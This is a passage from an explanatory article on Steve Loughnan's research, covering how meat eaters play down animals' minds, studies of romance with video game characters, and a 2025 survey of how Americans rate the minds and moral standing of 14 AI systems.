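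Another defense is to accept that an animal is intelligent but give that little weight. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) began with an animal nobody could have an interest in eating. They told 59 Americans about "trablans," an invented species on another planet, and described them as either intelligent or unintelligent. When the trablans were described as intelligent, 93.5% of participants voted against hunting them for food, compared with 60.7% when they were not. Because the researchers set the level of intelligence, this is experimental evidence that seeing more mind in an animal increases moral concern for it.

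They then gave 143 British pork eaters similar information about pigs, trablans or tapirs, which people eat in parts of Asia and South America. Participants rated moral standing from 0 to 100, mostly by saying how bad or guilty they felt about eating the animal and about how farmers treat it:

| Animal | Unintelligent | Intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
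| Trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |

The difference was statistically significant for the other animals but not for pigs, and Piazza and Loughnan concluded that intelligence had little effect on how much pigs matter to people who eat them. The participants had understood the information, since they rated the intelligent pigs 5.55 out of 7 for intelligence and the unintelligent ones 2.83. But the experiment doesn't establish that intelligence mattered less for pigs than for the other animals, because the test of that contrast was not significant (p = .319).

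In the next study, another 117 British participants read that pigs were either smarter or less smart than dogs. Some gave their own view, and others predicted the view of John, a dog owner whose favorite food is bacon. Learning that pigs were smart raised the pigs' moral standing by 30 points in John's predicted view but by only 9 in participants' own, and this time the interaction was significant (p = .018). Piazza and Loughnan found the same pattern in another sample of 168. People seem to expect the information to change others' views more than it changes their own. However, a story in which John discovers how clever pigs are hints that he will feel bad, which may have inflated the predictions.

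This finding is in tension with the rest of the theory. If a pig's intelligence has little effect on how much pork eaters think the pig matters, denying its intelligence shouldn't ease their conscience much. The finding and the theory could both be right if the capacity to suffer matters more than intelligence, because the 2016 experiments varied only intelligence.

### How people keep the conflict out of mind

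In their 2017 account of the meat paradox, Bastian and Loughnan used a version of dissonance theory in which conflicting thoughts cause discomfort because they get in the way of acting. Tan and colleagues summarize the conflict as one between a person's willingness to eat meat and their view of themselves as a good person who doesn't harm others. Playing down the animal's ability to suffer removes this conflict, so the person can eat meat without discomfort.

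Most people don't feel torn every time they eat a steak. Bastian and colleagues suggested in 2012 that repeated conflicts over a lifetime gradually settle how a person sees food animals, so that eating them causes less and less discomfort. Whole cultures could come to share such views, and butchers and farmers might hold them especially firmly. Their studies did not test this idea. It would explain why a single reminder in a laboratory changes people's ratings so little, but so would a theory in which dissonance plays only a minor role.

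People can also avoid the conflict by not learning about animals' minds. In *Unpalatable truths*, another paper Loughnan co-wrote, Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) found that among 311 British meat eaters, those more committed to eating meat were more likely to say they would rather not know about food animals' sentience (r = .26). In two further studies with 429 people in total, those more committed to eating meat were less interested in articles about intelligent pigs, but commitment did not predict interest in articles about intelligent dogs or unintelligent pigs.

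The team then measured behavior in two studies by asking a total of 707 meat eaters to browse a mock website, which in one study was an online butcher's shop. Pop-ups gave information about the minds of either food animals or companion animals. More committed meat eaters closed the pop-ups about food animals sooner, but not the ones about companion animals. They were not significantly less likely to click for more information, though only 42 people clicked.

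A general lack of interest in animals is unlikely to explain the avoidance, given the contrast between pigs and dogs. But the researchers measured commitment to meat rather than manipulating it, so they can't show that wanting to eat meat causes the avoidance. The associations were also weak. Participants generally preferred reading about intelligent animals over unintelligent ones, and even fairly committed meat eaters were somewhat open to the information.

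Some of what looks like motivated denial may just be how memory works. In the experiments reported in *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?*, participants learned about animals' minds and took a memory test a week later. By then, they had started to remember the animals as lacking minds. This happened both to people who eat meat and to people who don't, and guilt about eating meat can't explain the shift in the second group.

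Nearly all of these participants were Australian, British or American, and people elsewhere may think about meat differently. The 2022 study of moral circles found that the size of people's circles (their moral expansiveness) differs between countries, but it doesn't show whether eating meat makes anyone's circle smaller.

Loughnan's recent research on dairy could help separate the explanations. Drinking milk doesn't involve eating the cow, so milk drinkers may be less inclined to class her as food, but they still have a reason to avoid thinking about how farmers treat her. If they also see less mind in a cow when they are about to drink milk, that would be hard to explain by the food label alone.

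## How did he come to study artificial intelligence, and what did the studies find?

Loughnan's early papers used machines only as a comparison for people. He and Haslam tested whether people associate businesspeople with machines, but didn't ask what people think of machines. Anthropomorphism, thinking of a nonhuman thing as if it were human, is roughly the reverse of dehumanization. His University of Edinburgh page uses the word only for seeing humanity in animals, but it applies to machines at least as well.

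### Falling for a game character

Loughnan came to study artificial intelligence through Mayu Koike's doctoral research. In *Virtually in Love*, an Edinburgh thesis on romance with virtual agents, Koike (2020) thanks him as primary supervisor and calls it "a new topic of research." The thesis is about romantic video games, in which the player picks a character and builds a relationship by making choices. Koike began by surveying 43 and then 281 people in Japan online. They considered a human-like voice and touch important in such games, and those who wanted to improve their social skills or relieve negative emotions were keener to play.

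*Virtual relationships* (Koike and Loughnan, 2021) starts with Sal, a man who in 2009 married Nene, a character from the Nintendo game LovePlus. Koike and Loughnan saw him as an extreme case of something common. They thought existing theory explained how such relationships start, but not what happens over the following months. The main theory, SEEK, holds that people anthropomorphize things that look or act human, and do so more when they lack company or want to make sense of a complicated system. Researchers in human–computer interaction had studied "social presence," the feeling of dealing with a real person, but mostly with avatars, which a human controls.

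Koike and Loughnan proposed to fill this gap with research on how human relationships form, last and end. People tend to get close to others who are attractive, nearby and similar to them, and who share personal information. Virtual agents do well on the first two, since designers can make them good-looking and they are always available on a phone. Similarity is harder for something without a body, though anthropomorphism might help. Koike and Loughnan knew of no research on how any of the four factors affects the start of relationships with virtual agents, so this part of their paper is more a plan for research than a report of results.

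### Three studies of virtual romance

In *Virtually in love*, Koike, Loughnan and Stanton (2023) tested part of this plan. They recruited heterosexual women who had never played the game they were given. The women played two episodes on their phones in the laboratory, which took about 35 minutes. In the first study's game, the player was stranded on a tropical island with a man called Clyde. The other two studies used a game set at a university.

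Afterwards, the women rated how human-like the character was on 18 items adapted from Gray, Gray and Wegner's mind survey, such as whether he could understand how others feel. They also rated how authentic the relationship felt and how much they would want such a relationship if he were real. They reported their mood before and after playing.

| Study | Women | Human-likeness and authenticity | Authenticity and desire for a real relationship | Authenticity and change in positive mood |
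|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 61 | .42 | .73 | .28 |
| 1B | 104 | .53 | .60 | .27 |
| 2 | 78 | .30 | .60 | .32 |

Women who saw the character as more human-like felt that the relationship was more authentic, and those who felt that were more likely to want it in real life. These findings are all correlational, but the pattern held across two games and three samples, which is fairly convincing evidence that the associations exist.

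It is much less clear what causes what. The researchers didn't vary how human the character seemed, and nobody played a different kind of game for comparison. To try to determine the direction, they reversed their model so that authenticity came first and human-likeness second. The reversed model worked for desire but not for mood, which they took as some support for their original order. This support is weak, because the reversed model would also fail for mood if the feeling of a real bond came first and made players both happier and more inclined to see the character as human. Human-likeness would then have no link to mood once authenticity was accounted for.

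Average positive mood fell slightly in all three studies, by 0.13 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale, although Koike and her co-authors write of increased positive mood. Players who felt a stronger bond did better on this measure than the others.

Anthropomorphism had no reliable direct link to mood, only a link through authenticity. The authors say the same of the other outcomes, but when they pooled all 243 women, human-likeness still predicted desire for a real relationship after accounting for authenticity (β = .24). Hiroshima University's press release, *Research team explores virtual romantic relationships*, quotes Koike as saying that "anthropomorphism creates the feeling of authenticity," a stronger claim than the studies can support.

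In the last study, the women also had a five-minute conversation with an attractive man who was working with the researchers. Two coders rated from recordings how flirtatious, happy and relaxed each woman was. Nothing about the virtual romance predicted these ratings. The authors suggest that the games, with their mostly static cartoon characters, may have been too unrealistic to affect behavior. For the same reason, applying any of these results to chatbots that write their own replies would be risky.

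### Working with Ali Ladak and Matti Wilks

Ladak and Wilks, his co-authors on AI itself, were both at Edinburgh and had ties to the Sentience Institute, an American research organization. The institute's announcement of *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* lists Ladak as a researcher, Wilks as an advisory board member and Anthis, the fourth author, as a co-founder, but it lists no role for Loughnan.

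Pauketat (2021) writes in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* that the institute sees expanding people's moral circles as a key strategy for reducing s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), particularly those involving sentient AI. The overview also connects the two lines of research by listing Loughnan's 2010 study of animals beside a 2021 study by Ladak that used a similar measure of moral concern.

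In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Intelligences*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis start from two accounts of why people might care about an AI. These are mind perception and humanness, which covers both anthropomorphism and dehumanization.

Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks sorted the influences on people's judgments of AI in their 2024 review, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Some, such as mind perception, also affect how people judge other humans, while others, such as how strongly someone identifies as a science fiction fan, are specific to AI. (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff published a different review under the same title that year.)

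In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans. The strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs included fan identity, positive emotions toward AIs, "techno-animism" (the belief that technology can have a spirit) and "substratism" (prejudice against beings because of what they are made of).

An AI's own features also affect how wrong people think it is to harm it. In *Which artificial intelligences do people care about most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis had 1,163 people evaluate descriptions of AIs that varied on 11 features. Every feature made harming the AI seem more wrong. A human-like body and prosocial behavior, such as expressing emotion and cooperating, had the largest effects.

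### How people rated 14 AIs

Most earlier studies had asked about one AI, a few AIs, or "AI" in general. In their 2025 paper, Ladak, Wilks, Loughnan and Anthis compared real systems with each other and with more familiar things. They recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific, matching the national population on age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 975 after attention checks. Each person saw 13 of 26 entities in random order, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Of the 26, 14 were AIs, and the other 12 included a rock, a plate, a river, a corporation, five kinds of animal, a toddler and an adult.

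Participants answered two questions on each of four scales, from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"):

- **Agency:** how far the entity can make plans and work toward goals, and how far it can exercise self-control.
- **Experience:** how far it can feel physical or emotional pain, and how far it can feel pleasure.
- **Moral agency:** how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.
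- **Moral patiency:** how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how far it deserves moral concern.

| Scale | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
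| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Cicero is a program by Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, Jennie is a robot puppy for companionship, and Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner.

The paper's abstract correctly puts the AIs' agency between inanimate objects and ants, but it omits the odder results. Five AIs, including Cicero and the Tesla, did not differ significantly from a chicken, and Cicero did not differ significantly from a toddler. The toddler result may be largely due to the questions, since one of the two was about self-control.

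In 2007, Gray and colleagues' respondents rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child. In the new study, every AI scored far below a chimpanzee, despite nearly two decades of progress in AI. The questions may also explain this difference, since the 2007 measure of agency was broader and people may grant a machine memory or thought more readily than self-control.

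ChatGPT's ratings for experience did not differ significantly from those of a rock or a hard drive. Each entity received nearly 500 ratings, so any sizable difference would probably have shown up. Even Jennie was rated well below an ant and slightly below a corporation.

Of the qualities they rated, people attributed moral agency to the AIs most. The Tesla's moral agency rating was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's. Three AIs that talk with people, the humanoid robot Sophia and the chatbots Replika and Wysa, scored above every animal except the chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored level with a cat. All 14 AIs scored far below a corporation.

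The ability to plan doesn't explain this ranking. Cicero ranked first on agency, but on moral agency it ranked above only Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program. The authors suggest that people respond to how much harm a system could do. A car can kill someone, and a companion or mental health chatbot can hurt a vulnerable user. This explanation fits the first moral agency question especially well, because people may have answered it by thinking about how bad the harm would be. The authors worry that people will blame the machine for an accident and not hold its makers responsible.

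Every AI scored lower on moral patiency than the ant, the river and the corporation. In earlier research cited in the paper, people had similarly placed AIs and robots further from the center of their moral circle than apple trees and murderers.

### Does seeing a mind lead to moral concern?

Among the AIs, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did, as Gray and Wegner's theory would suggest. Each extra point of experience went with 0.43 more points of moral patiency, holding agency constant, compared with 0.20 for each extra point of agency, holding experience constant.

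The results for moral agency fit the theory less well. Experience predicted moral agency almost as strongly as agency did (0.26 against 0.28). Moral typecasting implies that an AI that seems more able to feel should seem less responsible, but here such an AI seemed more responsible.

The two dimensions of perceived mind also left much of moral patiency unexplained, accounting for only 18% of its variance. Jennie, for example, scored 12 points higher than Roomba on experience, which predicts a gap of about 5 points in moral patiency (12 × 0.43), but the actual gap was 17.5. Agency can't explain the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency score of all 14 AIs.

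The authors think bodies might matter, since the four AIs with the highest moral patiency (Jennie, Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla) all have one. But Roomba also has a body, and it ranked last. Resemblance to a living creature's body seems a better explanation for the top three, though it doesn't explain the Tesla's ranking.

In an exploratory analysis of all 26 entities, AIs also received less moral concern than other entities with the same perceived mind. The gap was about 18 points for entities with no perceived mind and shrank as perceived mind increased. This looks like a penalty for being an AI, but the comparison group included a river, which people may want to protect for reasons unrelated to its mind.

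People more familiar with AI rated the AIs slightly higher in moral patiency. If people deny the minds of AIs they use, as they do with animals they eat, one might expect the opposite. But the familiarity measure combined using AI with reading and watching stories about it, so it tests that idea poorly.

These findings are all correlational, but later experiments that Loughnan did not take part in provide better evidence on cause. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which the Sentience Institute has summarized, researchers gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased perceived mind and moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did.

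### Would people rate today's AIs the same way?

The participants were all American, and they judged each entity from a picture and two sentences, even though many of the AIs were unfamiliar to them. The study described ChatGPT as a chatbot that answers questions and provides information, but AI systems at the end of 2026 can do much more than that. Using an AI might also change how people rate it. In another study cited in the paper, people attributed more agency and more experience to ChatGPT after seeing its responses to just three prompts.

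The two-question scales are another weakness. Someone who says it would be wrong to harm a Tesla may be thinking of the owner's money, and someone who holds the car responsible may mean the company. The researchers checked and thought this unlikely to explain their results, but they recommend asking about owners and developers separately.

Other surveys differ widely on how many people see a mind in ChatGPT. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 10% of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought some existing AI was. But *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites two recent surveys in which most participants called ChatGPT conscious.

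Part of the disagreement is probably about words. The 2025 study covered only pleasure and pain, but a being could be conscious, meaning it has some subjective experience, without feeling either. Someone might also say that ChatGPT is a little conscious and still rate it near the bottom of a 100-point scale.

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) tested whether people would attribute more consciousness to AIs that were more human-like. Across five experiments with 3,455 participants, they asked people to imagine future AIs that look, act and function just like humans. On average, people still attributed very little consciousness to them. But people are often bad at predicting their own reactions, and they might respond differently if they lived with such an AI.

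### Does Loughnan think AIs deserve moral concern?

In separate philosophical work that Loughnan did not co-author, Ladak has argued that some AIs could qualify for moral standing even if they can't feel pleasure or pain. His candidates are AIs that are conscious and have preferences and goals, and perhaps unconscious ones whose preferences and goals are complex enough. The 2025 paper takes no position on whether any existing AI can feel.

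Loughnan comes closest to stating a public view on the subject in that paper, where he and his co-authors endorse Schwitzgebel and Garza's idea that designers should build AIs so that people attribute to them only as much moral agency and patiency as they really have. They think this is the best approach where the moral stakes are high, and a good starting point elsewhere. But to follow it, designers would need to know how much moral patiency an AI really has, which they can't learn from a survey of what people believe.
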